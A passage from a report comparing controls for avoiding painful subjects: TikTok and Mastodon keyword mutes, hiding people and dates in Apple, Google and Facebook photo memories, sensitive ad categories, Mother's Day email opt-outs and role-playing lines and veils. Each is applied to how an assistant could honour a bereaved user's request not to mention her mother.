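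The sliders required less typing, but participants struggled to work out what the levels meant. One man couldn't see why one insult counted as worse than another, and suggested cutting the five levels to three because neighbouring ones seemed similar. The difference between the two sliders also matters for topic bans, because "less often" could mean fewer mentions of every kind or only gentler mentions, and a user who picks it can't tell which she will get. Some photo apps offer similar levels for people in pictures.

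Many participants wanted examples of what each level would hide. But one objected that with examples, "you have to see the things that you didn't want to see", and preferred a statement of the criteria. Another thought making up an example would be unpleasant, and preferred to mark bad posts as she came across them. Jhaver and colleagues recommend letting users adjust a filter when they come across such posts and make exceptions for particular people or groups.

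Neither study shows how common these views are, since the samples were small and the later one favoured people likely to benefit from such tools. Both also concern abuse rather than grief, which probably affects the results. A filter for a bereavement should need less upkeep, because a user's relatives, unlike harassers, don't change their spelling to get round it. But a creator can borrow a list of misogynistic phrases because other women receive the same ones, while a grieving user has to add terms such as the name of her mother's hospital herself.

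Newer tools let users describe what they want to filter instead of listing words. In *Promptimizer* (2025), creators tested one called Puffin, and a man whose channel covers natural disasters used it to track people who "push agendas or conspiracy theories". He said YouTube's own tools, by contrast, mostly caught common negative comments. Users can also train a filter by labelling examples. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024) compares this method with writing rules and prompting a language model.

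### TikTok's related words

TikTok has tried to do some of this work for users. They could already filter videos by keyword, and in June 2025 it announced Smart Keyword Filters, which use AI to block similar words too. In an example from Engadget's *TikTok is making it easier to control what is (and isn't)*, the app may also block "renovations" for someone who filters "remodeling". TikTok's careers site says that more than 23 million daily users had filtered at least one keyword, but many still reported seeing related videos. Someone who blocked "cat" could still get "kitten" or "c@t". Language models now expand the keyword into synonyms, slang and related terms, and the filter checks captions, descriptions and alt-text (written descriptions of images) for them.

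Users can apparently see the expansion, but it is less clear whether they can correct it. TikTok said in *More ways to discover new content and creators you love* (2025) that the tool shows which extra keywords it is filtering, and that users would be able to select or deselect them "in the months to come". The careers page, written after the launch, doesn't mention this option and says only that users manage their filters in the same way as before. If the option exists, it is a good way to settle borderline cases, since a user can reject "kitten" more easily than she could have thought of it. If it doesn't, a user who sees that TikTok has interpreted her filter too broadly may only be able to remove the filter or turn off the setting.

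TikTok reports fewer complaints about unwanted content, fewer dislikes and greater satisfaction, but it gives no figures, and the page with these results is partly meant to recruit engineers. Fewer complaints would also be weak evidence that the filter had the right scope, because a filter that hid far too much would reduce complaints too.

The expansion is also based on the word alone, not on the user's reason for muting it. Given "mum", a language model can easily add "mom" and "mummy", which are other words for anybody's mother. It has no grounds for adding "hospice", because the word "mum" doesn't indicate that the user's mother died in one. So the filter may become much broader and still miss what the user wanted to avoid. To add the right words, TikTok would have to know why the user muted "mum", and the keyword form doesn't collect that.

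TikTok also offers a weaker control, "Manage Topics", which it announced in the same post. Users can adjust how often they see each of more than ten broad topics, such as travel or sports. TikTok warns that these settings won't eliminate any topic, so it distinguishes "less often" from "not at all" more clearly than OpenAI does with its button. But the listed topics are too broad to single out a subject like bereavement.

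Suppose an assistant had a form like Mastodon's, and the user whose mother has died filled it in. She might enter "mother", apply the ban everywhere except a project about the estate, choose complete hiding and set no expiry. That would take under a minute, she wouldn't have to explain herself, and she could still get help with probate inside the project. But if the assistant matched the word literally, it would block not only the suggestion to phone her mother and the Mother's Day reminder, as she might want, but also any reference to a friend's mother. It would let through the novel about grief and the hospital, and the recipe as long as the assistant didn't say whose it was. The form also has no field for silent use, so she couldn't tell the assistant whether to keep the anniversary free. If she had typed "my mother", as people naturally would, the ban wouldn't even stop the phone suggestion,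 because the assistant would say "your mother".

### When a mute should end

The short durations on these menus suit subjects that stop mattering by themselves. Facebook gave spoilers as the reason when it began testing a 30-day mute in June 2018, and its *Keyword Snooze* (2018) uses the last episode of a series and a long-awaited film sequel as examples. Users opened a menu on a post and chose from the nouns in the post. For a post about England beating Tunisia at the World Cup, the choices were "World Cup", "England" and "Tunisia". MacRumors (2018) reported that Facebook then hid posts containing the chosen words, but that it didn't suggest synonyms and advertisements still appeared. Facebook ended the test by January 2021 without giving a reason, so its end isn't evidence that people disliked expiry dates.

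The snooze did have one advantage for somebody avoiding a painful subject. She chose words already on the screen when they bothered her, instead of opening a settings page and typing them. Jhaver and colleagues later recommended controls of this kind. The drawback was that she had to see at least one upsetting post before she could snooze the rest.

Threads, Meta's text-based network, has a feature called "Dear Algo" that lets a user write a request about her feed in ordinary language. The request expires after a short time, so a misunderstanding wouldn't affect her feed for long. She could describe a subject that no keyword captures, such as posts about losing a parent. But grief lasts longer than the request, so she would have to submit it again each time it expired to keep those posts away.

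Fixed menus have the same problem. They offer nothing between a month and forever, so a user who expects to feel differently in a year has to choose a period that is far too short or one with no end. A 30-day mute on X, set on the day of a death, would need twelve renewals to last past the first anniversary, and a one-week filter on Mastodon would need fifty-two.

A service can let a ban lapse silently, ask the user whether to renew it, or keep it until she removes it. A silent lapse requires no action from her on the day, but she may have forgotten the date, and the date has nothing to do with her grief. A 30-day mute set on 10 April 2026 ran out on 10 May, which was Mother's Day in the United States. A one-year ban set on the day of the death would end as relatives began posting about the anniversary. X shows the period next to each muted word, and Mastodon keeps expired filters so that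 users can reactivate them, but both features help only users who think to look.

A renewal prompt prevents that surprise but causes a smaller one, because "Your mute for 'mum' ends tomorrow. Keep it?" is itself an unrequested mention of her mother. A monthly prompt would remind her twelve times a year. The service could soften this by using a neutral title chosen by the user, as in "Filter 3 ends tomorrow". If she doesn't answer, the service should renew the mute, since somebody who can't face the question is probably the person who most needs the ban to continue.

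An indefinite ban spares the user a prompt or expiry on an unlucky date, but it over-blocks more as time passes. Five years on, a mute for "mum" might hide a friend's news that she is going to be a mum. X and Mastodon both make mutes permanent by default, and for a painful subject that is probably right, at least at first. If an unwanted reminder is much worse than a missed post, the service should keep the ban even when the user fairly likely no longer needs it. This is a judgement, because none of these studies compared the three endings, let alone with bereaved people.

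There are gentler ways to end a ban than any of these. Mastodon can already hide a post completely or put it behind a warning that the user can open, so a filter could switch from hiding posts to showing the warning after a year instead of expiring. The user would then know the posts were there and could decide each time whether to read one. If a user who banned the topic of her mother starts discussing her with an assistant, it can help and then ask whether she still wants the ban. She has just raised the subject herself, so the question won't be an unwelcome reminder, but one conversation about her mother doesn't mean she wants the assistant to start another.

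## Hiding people and dates from photo memories

Phones and social networks pick out a user's old photographs and show them to her unasked, usually as "memories". These can be just as painful as the posts from other people that she avoids by muting a word. Some of these apps let her choose how completely to hide a person, which makes them a useful test of strictness levels.

### Facebook's Year in Review

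On Christmas Eve 2014, Facebook showed the web consultant Eric Meyer an advertisement for Year in Review, an app that turned a user's past twelve months into an album. He had chosen not to make one. The advertisement read "Eric, here's what your year looked like!" above a picture of his daughter Rebecca, who had died that year. Meyer writes in *Inadvertent Algorithmic Cruelty* (2014) that the advertisement kept coming back with different festive backgrounds. He could hide it using a drop-down menu, but he thought many people wouldn't know that.

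Facebook selected posts by how much response they had drawn, according to PBS's *Facebook's inability to be 'human' results in messy 'Year in Review'* (2014), so a sad photograph with many likes could feature prominently. One of Meyer's readers suggested a filter that would look for words like "condolences" in at least a tenth of the comments on a picture. But other readers' replies suggest that detecting grief wouldn't have been enough. One had lost their mother in February, and their album began in April or May with no way to add the earlier months, which felt like "FB somehow erasing my loss". Another was hurt to find their dead father at the beginning and end of the album, but posted it anyway to share the truth about the year. A perfect grief detector would have erased more of the first reader's loss and hidden what the second reader chose to share.

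Meyer proposed that Facebook not fill in a picture until it was sure the user wanted to see pictures from the year. It could offer a preview with a yes or no and, if the user declined, ask whether to offer again later or never. Neither question mentions Rebecca or a death, and he could have answered both without explaining himself. They avoid the painful subject by asking about the whole album, so a parent who wanted to see everything from the year except the illness would have to refuse all of it.

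Facebook apologised to Meyer (SFist, 2014). It later let users block particular people and dates from On This Day, a feature that resurfaced posts from the same date in earlier years. According to Facebook's *Engineering for nostalgia*, automatic filters first remove some posts, the user's blocklist then removes more, and a machine-learning model ranks the rest. *All of Your Facebook Memories Are Now in One Place* (Hod, 2018) announced the feature's expansion into today's Memories page and reported that more than 90 million people a day were using On This Day. Hod adds that research suggests this kind of reminiscing can improve people's mood. If so, hiding too many memories could deprive users of that benefit.

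### The current controls

Apple describes its options in *Feature a person, a place, or memory less often in Photos*, and Google describes its own in *Find & manage your featured memories*. AARP, an American organisation for older people, gives the clearest description of Facebook's options.

| App | What the user can suppress | Levels | Effect on group photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Photos | People and pets | "Feature This Person Less" or "Never Feature This Person" | Apple doesn't specify |
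| Apple Photos | Days and places | "Feature Less" only | Apple doesn't specify |
| Google Photos | People and pets | "Show less" or "Blocked" | "Show less" may leave the person in group photos, while "Blocked" removes those photos too |
| Google Photos | Dates | Hidden or not | All photos taken on that date disappear |
| Facebook Memories | People, dates or ranges of dates, and, in the mobile app, keywords | Hidden or not | AARP doesn't specify |

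Unlike the forms for muting words, none of these menus has an option for how long the ban should last. Mac users can also turn off memories of holiday events in their country or region, according to Apple's *Feature a person, a place, or holidays less often in Photos*. If Apple counts Mother's Day among these events, a user whose mother has died could avoid memories of that day without saying anything about her mother, though she would also stop seeing memories of Christmas.

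Each ban also applies in a particular place, which the user might easily guess wrong. Google's applies to the featured memories carousel at the top of the app but not to Moments, another part of the app that holds albums. Google warns that face hiding may not work perfectly in all photos, and it suggests hiding a date instead if the user can't find a face.

Hiding a person can block more than the user expects. Once she hides anyone, Google stops showing shared albums on her television or smart display if she hasn't saved them to her library, because they might contain the hidden face. If she hides her mother, for example, an unsaved shared album of her niece's wedding could disappear from her television.

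The meaning of "hide" has also changed. Android Police's *How to hide people, pets, dates and certain creation types* (2021) reports that hiding a face in Google Photos affected search as well as memories, and an older version of Google's help text gives the same rule. The current page mentions only the carousel, although Google's *Set up & manage your face groups* adds that a blocked face also disappears from the "People & pets" page.

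Removing a person from search goes against what many people want from a ban. One of Meyer's readers kept seeing a photo of their dead parents dancing because Facebook crashed whenever they tapped "I don't want to see this". The reader called it "A picture I want to keep, when I want to go looking for it." They objected to Facebook bringing up the subject but still wanted to be able to return to it themselves. Apple says its levels adjust memories, featured photos and the home-screen widget, but its *Find People and Pets in Photos on your iPhone or iPad* says that a user who chooses to feature a person less must reset that choice to see the person in the People & Pets collection again. The pictures stay in the library, but choosing the milder level removes the obvious place to look for them.

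### Four meanings of "less"

Photo apps offer fewer levels than the sliders that Jhaver and colleagues tested, but the milder one is still unclear.

Google defines "Show less" to mean that the user won't get memories about that person, who may still appear in a group photo in a memory about something else. But Tom's Guide's *Google Photos is giving you better control over who shows up* says the button means the person won't appear "nearly as often". On that reading, a portrait of the mother could still appear in a memory, only less often, which Google's definition rules out.

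Writers disagree in the same way about Apple's "less", which Apple doesn't define. Gizmodo's *How to Block Someone From Appearing in Your iPhone Photo Memories* (2023) says "less" removes individual pictures but may leave a few group ones, while "never" removes both. Hill, in *You can hide people from your iPhone memories*, says "less" reduces how often the person appears. Neither writer reports testing it, so a user can't tell from these articles which is right.

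Facebook's *Improving the Experience When Relationships End* (2015) introduced an option to "see less" of a former partner without unfriending or blocking them. The former partner's posts would not show up in the News Feed, and Facebook would stop suggesting their name when the user wrote a message or tagged a photo. Here "less" meant "never" in the feed, but the person remained visible elsewhere.

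So "less" can mean fewer appearances, only incidental appearances, or none in a particular place. It can also mean milder material, as it did in Jhaver and colleagues' intensity slider.

Facebook's separate setting for how often it notifies people about memories has a similar problem with its strictest option. The choices are "All Memories", "Highlights" and "None", and AARP says that with "None" Facebook won't show any memories. But a writer for The Next Web (2020) had switched these notifications off and still found memories in his feed from time to time. Facebook may have changed the setting since then. If it hasn't, "None" stops only the notifications, which is reasonable for a notification setting but doesn't help someone who wants to avoid the pictures in their feed.

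### Hiding a date

Hiding dates seems more exact than hiding people, and it lets a user suppress a bad month without looking at anybody's face. The date she enters is when the picture was taken or posted, not the later date when the reminder appears. Taylor, in *How to filter Facebook Memories to avoid painful reminders*, gives the example of someone who doesn't want to see what they posted during the attacks of 2001 each September. They would enter 11 September 2001 as both the first and last date.

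If the woman whose mother died in March 2026 hid that month, photographs of the hospital and the funeral would stop appearing in her memories. A cheerful picture of her mother from March 2015 could still appear on the anniversary of the death. To see no memories on the anniversary, she would need to block them by the day they are shown, and the date controls don't offer that.

Hiding a single date can also miss some photographs. Google files photographs taken before 4 a.m. under the previous day. If hidden dates follow the same rule and her mother died at two in the morning, hiding the date on the death certificate could leave the photographs from that night in place. Hiding a range of dates avoids this, but also hides photographs of whatever else happened that week.

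In Apple's photo app, she can choose to feature a day or place less only from a memory the app has already made, so she must receive a memory of the hospital before she can suppress it. Hiding a person requires less waiting, but on an iPhone she still has to find a picture of them. Digital Camera World's *I'm trying to forget my ex this Valentine's Day* advises choosing a photo that's "not too triggering". On Facebook she types a name instead, which is probably easier to bear.

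### What a blocked name misses

Even a control that perfectly removed one person would miss much of what upsets people. The best evidence for this comes from *Am I Never Going to Be Free of All This Crap?* (Pinter, Jiang and colleagues, 2019). The researchers interviewed 19 adults in the United States, aged 19 to 46, who had each had an unexpected and upsetting encounter with content about a former partner on Facebook, between six days and five years after the break-up. They recruited participants through public social media posts and a university class, and coded the interview transcripts for recurring themes.

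Ten participants described painful memories in On This Day, six described posts in the News Feed, and eleven described upsetting material in shared spaces, such as groups, event pages and the comments under a mutual friend's photo. Some described more than one of these. In one On This Day case, Facebook showed a man in the middle of a divorce an old message from his wife calling him the best husband ever, which a ban on memories involving her could have prevented.

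Many of the others would have been much harder to catch. One man had been unfriended by his former boyfriend but still came across his ex's comment on a friend's picture. One woman kept seeing posts about her former mother-in-law's blog, which covered her ex-husband's daily life and his wedding to someone else. Another had blocked her ex-husband, his family and their mutual friends, but Facebook then suggested that she befriend relatives of the woman his girlfriend was still married to. She didn't know those relatives, so she couldn't have put them on a blocklist in advance.

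Pinter and colleagues call these leftover connections the "social periphery", which includes things as well as people. *Even after blocking an ex on Facebook, the platform promotes painful reminders*, Pinter's article about the same interviews, describes an old photograph from a participant's beach holiday with a former partner. The photograph hurt the participant even though the former partner wasn't in it, so face recognition could work flawlessly and still let it through.

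So a ban on a named person can identify that person exactly and still miss related material that hurts the user. Pointing to a face establishes who the user means, which OpenAI's "don't bring up Stan again" does not, but neither settles how much related material the ban covers. An assistant connected to email, a calendar and photographs has even more related people and things to deal with than a social network does. For the bereaved user, these might include her aunt, the solicitor, the florist who did the funeral and the invoice for the headstone, and her mother's name would appear in connection with only some of them.

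Pinter and colleagues advise against blocking everything connected to the person. Their example is a theatre production starring a mutual friend, to which the ex has also been invited. Facebook shouldn't promote the play because the ex is going, but hiding it could deprive the user of an evening she'd enjoy. Hiding only the guest list might not protect her either, since she could then run into the ex at the theatre, which could be worse than reading his name. The researchers suggest showing the time and place first, and the guest list only if the user opens it. An assistant could treat the aunt's email similarly, telling the user that she has written about arrangements for Saturday and leaving the user to open it.

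Participants had reasons for not using the strong controls available to them. Only four of the 19 actively used Facebook's unfriend or block features, and seven stayed friends with their exes on the site. The divorcing man learned during his interview that he could block his wife from On This Day, but he hesitated. They had been together for 13 years, some of the memories were good, and he wondered, "what else am I losing?" Blocking her relatives and school friends as well seemed impossible to him: "Like where does it stop?"

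The user is describing the problem of scope, which he noticed when he considered the control, before it had hidden anything. Pinter and Brubaker (2022), in *Behold the Once and Future Me*, describe a break-up as two people coming to see themselves as less of a "we" and more of a "me". A photograph of the couple belongs to both of them, so blocking the wife would also hide the husband's own past, including pictures of himself that he might have wanted to see.

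The 2019 study doesn't show how often such encounters happen, since everyone in it had already had one. It didn't compare controls, and knowing about the blocklist might have prevented some of the On This Day encounters. Its participants had also lost partners who were still alive, posting and making new friends. A mother who has died no longer posts or makes friends, so her daughter may receive fewer new reminders through other people. Old photographs, places and relatives' posts probably remind people in much the same way in both cases.

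### "Less" and "never" for an assistant

Like the forms for muting words, levels don't require a reason, and they take only one tap. Role-players can agree on levels before a game and ask what someone means, but in an app, the label has to make the meaning clear.

Suppose an assistant let a user choose "less" or "never" for the topic of her mother, with roughly the meanings that Google gives its two levels. Under "less", the assistant wouldn't volunteer anything mainly about her mother, but could mention her mother in passing. Under "never", the assistant wouldn't volunteer any mention of her mother.

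| Possible mention | "Less" | "Never" |
|---|---|---|
| A suggestion to phone her | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A Mother's Day reminder that doesn't refer to her | Allowed | Allowed |
| A recipe she taught the user | Allowed, even as "your mother's recipe" | Allowed only if it leaves her out |
| A novel about grief | Allowed | Allowed |
| The user's own question about probate | Not covered | Not covered |
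| A friend's mother | Allowed | Allowed |
| The hospital where she died | Allowed, even with a passing reference to her death | Allowed only as a place |
| Quietly keeping the anniversary of her death free | Not covered | Not covered |

The levels differ on only two of the eight cases, the recipe and the hospital. Both levels prevent the phone suggestion, which is a considerable benefit for one tap. Both allow the Mother's Day reminder, the novel and the friend's mother because the user's own mother isn't in them, just as the former partner wasn't in the beach photograph. The user hasn't approved any of these three, and she may have chosen "never" believing that it covered them all.

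"Less" also works worse in conversation than in a photo album. A face at the edge of a group picture is usually easier to bear than a portrait, so it makes sense for a milder level to keep group pictures. But a passing reference in conversation can be harder to bear than a direct one. For example, "There's a pharmacy next to the hospital where your mother died" mentions her only to give directions, and the user has no warning. An assistant that copied the photo apps' rule would allow that sentence under "less".

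If the assistant instead took "less" to mean less often, it couldn't use the level to decide any of the eight cases. The level would limit how many mentions she got in a month but not which ones, so the only one she got might be the suggestion to phone.

Google's menu has a sentence under each label explaining what will happen, so the user doesn't have to interpret "less" herself. This is worth copying. An assistant could write, "Less: I won't start talking about her, but her name may come up when something else involves her," and "Never: I won't mention her unless you do." These sentences take a few seconds to read, don't describe an upsetting example, and settle who may raise the subject. They might not match what she wants, but she would find that out before the assistant acted on them.

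An assistant should probably default to "never" if the user doesn't choose, because the worst mentions do more harm than a missing recipe credit. She could switch to "less" later, if she can change one ban without affecting the others. In 2023, Gizmodo found that iPhone users who wanted to see one hidden person again had to unhide everyone and then hide the others again. Apple now describes a reset for a single person, so someone who gets back together with an ex can unhide him without also unhiding her mother.

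## Sensitive advertising categories and Mother's Day opt-outs

Advertising platforms and shops write the list of subjects themselves, so a user only has to recognise one and switch it off. This is less work than hiding her mother in a photo app, where she has to find her mother's face.

### Google's and Meta's lists

Google lets people limit ads about five topics: alcohol, dating, gambling, pregnancy and parenting, and weight loss. It says it chose these topics through extensive research into what users find most sensitive. Each topic is on by default, and users can turn it off on a page called My Ad Center, which then labels it "Limited by you". The setting applies to Search, YouTube and Discover, Google's feed of recommended articles, while the user is signed in. Google started with alcohol and gambling ads on YouTube in December 2020 and added the other three topics in 2022, according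 to 9to5Google's *Google now lets you limit gambling, dating, pregnancy, and other sensitive ads* (2022).

Google promises only to reduce these advertisements. In a 2024 version of the help page, it said it would make its "best attempt" not to show them, and the current page uses the word "limit". Google lists two exceptions in both versions. An ad for something else can include the topic in passing, as when someone in an airline ad drinks champagne. And a person who limits dating ads but then searches for dating apps may see ads for them. Google's limit therefore allows passing references and lets the user raise the subject herself, while OpenAI leaves both questions open for its button.

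Google's page for users doesn't define any of the five topics. On a separate page for websites that carry its ads, Google defines weight loss as including dieting and related products and programmes, but not healthy eating or general fitness. If the same definition applies to the user's switch, someone recovering from an eating disorder could limit "weight loss" and still see ads for gyms.

Facebook's list also began with two topics, alcohol and parenting. Facebook told Business Insider that it chose them because they came up most often in its research (*Facebook will let people block certain types of ads*). Popular Science's *Facebook is making a big change in how it serves ads* reports that Facebook later added pets and politics, and planned to add gambling and weight loss. The list seems to have grown since. Instagram, which Meta also owns, now tells users to tap a search bar, pick a topic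 from a drop-down list and select either "Show less ads about this topic" or "No preference". Facebook also once let users hide a topic for six months, a year or permanently, according to Cool Mom Tech (2018).

A longer list covers more subjects but saves the user less work. She can read five topics in a few seconds, but she may have to search a long list, which means typing the word she wants to avoid.

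Spotify's use of "less" is also ambiguous. Its *Managing your ad preferences* lists Google's five topics plus politics. Users choose what they would like to "hear less often", but Spotify says it will do its best to exclude those ads altogether.

### Testing "See less"

Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, tested whether Meta's control has any effect. According to the help text they reproduce, a user who picks "See less" will get fewer ads about the topic, and advertisers can't target her for an interest in it. They recruited 201 Facebook users and assigned the topic of parenting to the 110 who lived with a child under ten and "body weight control" to the other 91, who had dieted. They asked a random half of each group to select "See less" for their topic. Participants shared the ads in their feeds before this step, immediately after it and about a week later. The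 researchers scored each ad 0, 0.5 or 1 for how closely it related to the topic.

| Average relatedness of ads | Before | About a week after |
|---|---|---|
| Parenting, "See less" | 0.163 | 0.139 |
| Parenting, no change | 0.130 | 0.191 |
| Body weight, "See less" | 0.038 | 0.114 |
| Body weight, no change | 0.029 | 0.161 |

Three of the four scores rose, and only the score for the parenting group that used "See less" fell. The increases were probably in part because the researchers had sent participants to relevant advertisers' websites if they saw no related ads. For both topics, people who used the control fared somewhat better than those who didn't, but neither difference was statistically significant. Castleman and Korolova conclude that the control is ineffective. People who used it did keep seeing ads on the topic, but only 46 people used it for parenting and 28 for body weight, and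 each shared seven or eight ads per round, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

The researchers suspect that the control no longer matches how Meta selects ads. "See less" stops advertisers from choosing people by their interest in a topic. Meta's newer tools instead use AI to pick an audience from browsing and purchases, without any stated interest. The researchers couldn't confirm their suspicion because Meta doesn't disclose which ads use these tools. An assistant could fail in the same way if it applied a ban to the label "mother" while the model kept inferring things from the user's emails.

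Some of the apparent failures may also have been disagreements about scope. The researchers wrote their own definition of body weight control and gave fitness products and services the full score of 1. Google's definition of weight loss excludes general fitness ads. If Meta used a similar definition, it never promised to reduce the gym ads that the researchers counted against its control.

### Gillian Brockell's advertisements

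Gillian Brockell, a video editor at The Washington Post, was 32 weeks pregnant when her son died in November 2018, according to BuzzFeed News' *This Mom Of A Stillborn Baby Is Calling On Tech Companies*. In an open letter the next month, which the NZ Herald republished, she wrote that after she came home from hospital, her phone showed the same ads as when he was alive. She clicked "I don't want to see this ad" and gave the reason "It's not relevant to me". By her account, the software then treated her as having given birth to a healthy baby and began showing her ads for nursing bras and pushchairs.

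She couldn't see how the system had reached that conclusion, and the ads may have changed for another reason. But "not relevant" fits both a woman who has had her baby and a woman who has lost hers, and only the second wants the whole subject to stop. Selecting "parenting" from a list would have told the system to stop the whole subject without her having to give a reason.

Facebook's vice-president of advertising, Rob Goldman, replied that users could already block ads on some painful topics, including parenting. Brockell knew this and had looked for the setting a few days earlier, but couldn't find it. She blamed the confusion of grief. The table shows how much a "pregnancy and parenting" category would probably have helped. Facebook's label was just "parenting", so it might not have covered even the maternity wear.

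| What she received | Covered by "pregnancy and parenting"? |
|---|---|
| Ads for maternity wear | Yes |
| Ads for nursing bras, pushchairs and baby-sleep DVDs | Yes |
| Ads from Etsy, an online marketplace, for nursery ornaments | Doubtful, since an ornament isn't obviously a baby product |
| An ad about adoption | Unclear |
| An email from Experian, a credit-reporting company, about registering her baby | No, because the setting doesn't control email |

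The adoption ad reproduced in The Mighty's *Woman's Open Letter After Her Son's Stillbirth Captures How Painful Social Media* (2018) is the hardest of these to classify. A company could reasonably file adoption under parenting or under legal and social services, and the person ticking the box can't tell which it chose. Under Google's rules, an airline ad with a baby in it would also get through. The category might also hide too much, such as a book for bereaved parents if the company filed it under parenting.

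Brockell wanted the companies to turn the ads off automatically. She wrote that she had never asked for baby ads, and that software that could detect a pregnancy could surely detect that it had ended. An automatic shutoff would have spared her the search for a setting, though some of Eric Meyer's readers had objected to Facebook leaving their losses out.

Outside the big platforms, bereaved parents usually have to unsubscribe from emails one by one, according to the Miscarriage Association's *Targeted advertising and how to stop it* (2019), although a free British register reduces baby-related post from many senders at once. The charity suggests that a relative or friend could take these steps instead. Category lists make this easy, because the helper can tick "pregnancy and parenting" without knowing the user's private wishes in detail.

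### Skipping Mother's Day

Bloom & Wild, a British online florist, used to receive occasional emails from customers who found Mother's Day difficult. Its co-founder Aron Gelbard told the Big Issue, in *'It feels like performative empathy'*, that staff moved these people to a separate mailing list and returned them to the main one afterwards. In 2019 the company instead asked everyone on its list whether they wanted to skip Mother's Day emails. Customers could follow a link to a simple page and opt out, and the company then removed them from the upcoming campaign, according to *Bloom & Wild Lives Out Its Core Values Through a Customer-First Campaign*, a case study by Braze, whose software the company used.

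Other retailers copied the idea, usually sending the offer shortly before their own campaign. Etsy sent its first in the last week of March 2021, a week before its Mother's Day campaign and about six weeks before the American holiday (Marketing Brew, 2021). Parachute, which sells bedding, sent one in mid-April that also covered Father's Day (Zillman, 2021, *Why Parachute and Etsy let subscribers opt out of Mother's Day marketing*). Tiffany was still sending such offers in April 2026 (National Jeweler, 2026, *The Thought Process Behind the Mother's Day Email Opt-Out*).

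One opt-out click applies to one company's emails about one or two occasions, often for one year. This makes its scope clearer than that of almost any other ban in this report, but a user on fifty mailing lists has to opt out fifty times. The opt-out is also tied to the day rather than to the person a user may be grieving. Vikki Randles, a marketing expert who lost her father eight years earlier, told the BBC that she usually stays opted in to Father's Day emails because she buys presents for her husband on their children's behalf.

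Companies and their suppliers have published several figures for how many people accept the offer:

- Bloom & Wild had 17,000 opt-outs within 24 hours in 2019. Braze puts the total at close to 18,000, so nearly everyone who opted out seems to have done so on the first day.
- Three Ships, a beauty brand, told Marketing Brew that about 280 customers opted out, or roughly 0.5%.
- DoorDash, a delivery company, had more than 80,000 opt-outs by 26 April 2023, according to Axios' *Brands allow customers to opt out of Mother's Day marketing* (2023).
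- Omnisend, which sells email-marketing software, found that 5% of people accepted. MediaPost reports that this came from a study of a million of its clients' emails.

People say they opt out far more often than this. In a 2022 survey by the software-review company Capterra, which Holistic Email Marketing's *Holiday email opt-outs* summarises, 39% said they always or usually accept offers to opt out, but only 7% said holiday emails made them sad. They most often opted out of emails about Back to School and Valentine's Day. Many of them probably just want less email. This helps protect a bereaved user's privacy, since a shop can't infer from her click that her mother has died.

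None of these figures include people who were upset by the opt-out offer itself. A woman who is upset by the subject line and deletes the email looks the same in the data as one who is looking forward to Mother's Day.

### When the offer is the reminder

Ellie Hatto, who lost her father to suicide in 2013, told the Big Issue that emails about Father's Day, "even 'opt-outs'", are "uninvited reminders". Charlotte Andrews, whose father died in 2020, writes in the BBC article *Has Father's Day grief become a marketing tool?* that she received more messages about avoiding Father's Day than adverts for it. In the same article, the grief counsellor Julie Lamont says the idea began as a compassionate one but has become "tortuous" for people coping with loss. In *Avoiding Mother's Day as a bereaved parent*, the baby-loss charity Tommy's says that the number of these emails can itself be triggering,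 and suggests that a loved one could go through them for you.

Others welcome the offer. Debbie Nahid, who grew up without a father, told the Big Issue that she opts out whenever she can because the emails bring back traumatic memories. WHYY's *In a grief-filled year, brands from Etsy to Pandora let you skip* describes the reaction as overwhelmingly positive. It was published when the practice was still a small trend, and much of the later anger is about how many offers people receive. An assistant that asked once would avoid that complaint, but Hatto's objection applies even to a single message.

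Asking people every year whether they want to opt out makes the problem worse. Chris Hoyle, who grew up in foster care, was annoyed when the supermarket Tesco asked whether he wanted to opt out of Father's Day "for this year", because he thought opting out once should be enough. A one-year ban may still suit someone who expects the day to become easier.

Bloom & Wild stopped sending the opt-out offers in 2024. Customers can now mute Mother's Day, Father's Day, Valentine's Day and Grandparents' Day on a preference page, and their choice lasts until they change it. The company points customers to the page when they sign up and at times of year away from these occasions, and Gelbard says it doesn't message anyone about a particular occasion. Hoyle approved because people can deal with all the difficult days at once.

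A common objection is that few people find or use such pages. StrategiQ's *When does 'thoughtful' marketing become thoughtless messaging?* calls them one of the most underused features in email marketing. StrategiQ is a marketing agency and gives no figures, so Brockell's failed search is stronger evidence. Showing the page at sign-up reaches everybody, but too early for a customer whose mother dies later. An occasional message saying "Choose which occasions you hear about" could reach her after the death without naming any occasion. She would see the words "Mother's Day" only if she opened the list, and by then she would be expecting something like it.

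### What a list can capture

A user can choose from a list without describing her loss, and recognising a category is easier than thinking of one. The company can also publish what each category includes, though Google's page for users does not. The main weakness of a list is that somebody else chose the subjects. Google and Facebook both used research into what users most often found sensitive, which will miss anything painful to only a few people. Google's five topics include neither bereavement nor divorce. Longer lists, such as the checklists some role-players use, miss less but take longer to read and show the user more unpleasant subjects.

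Suppose an assistant offered the user whose mother has died a list that included "Parents", "Death and bereavement" and "Mother's Day". The obvious choice, "Death and bereavement", would exclude the novel about grief but might not prevent the suggestion to phone her mother, because a sentence about phoning someone isn't about death. "Parents" would prevent that, but would also rule out mentioning a friend's mother. "Mother's Day" would stop the reminder, even if she still wanted to buy flowers for her mother-in-law. If the assistant copied Google's exceptions, it would answer her own question about probate and could mention the recipe or the hospital in passing, perhaps with a painful reference to her mother. The assistant still wouldn't know from the three boxes whether to keep the anniversary free. She could tick all three in a few seconds without writing about her mother, but she would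 ban several things she wanted, and none of the boxes would refer specifically to her mother.

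## Lines, veils and the X-Card in role-playing games

In a tabletop role-playing game, a few people make up a story together by talking. Most play one character each, while the game master, or GM, describes the world and everyone else in it. They improvise, so nobody knows in advance what the story will contain, and a scene one player enjoys may remind another of a traumatic experience. Players have therefore developed ways to agree on what to leave out. Unlike someone ticking a box on an advertising page, players set these limits with people who can ask what they mean.

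Rascal's *The X-Card was created because Dave didn't like the vibe* reports that most games now at least mention some way to communicate discomfort. But *Masculinity at the Table*, by Hilman, Hirst and colleagues, points out that the latest core rulebook for Dungeons & Dragons, by far the most popular of these games, doesn't explicitly mention one.

### Lines and veils

The game designer Ron Edwards distinguished two kinds of limit in *Sex and Sorcery* (2003). A line marks something that may not occur in the story, while a veil covers something that may occur but that nobody describes or acts out. In his example of a veil, a player announces that his character is taking a demon into an alley for sex. The game master nods, the sex becomes part of the story without anyone describing it, and the narration resumes when the two come out.

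Edwards says the most sensitive person in the group sets the line. He offers no rule for veils, but thinks people tend to veil whatever is close to their own lives. Players can describe a sword fight in gory detail because they are unlikely to have one with each other, while almost all of them have romantic relationships to worry about. By that reasoning, a deathbed scene that is harmless fantasy to most players may need a veil if one of them has just lost a parent.

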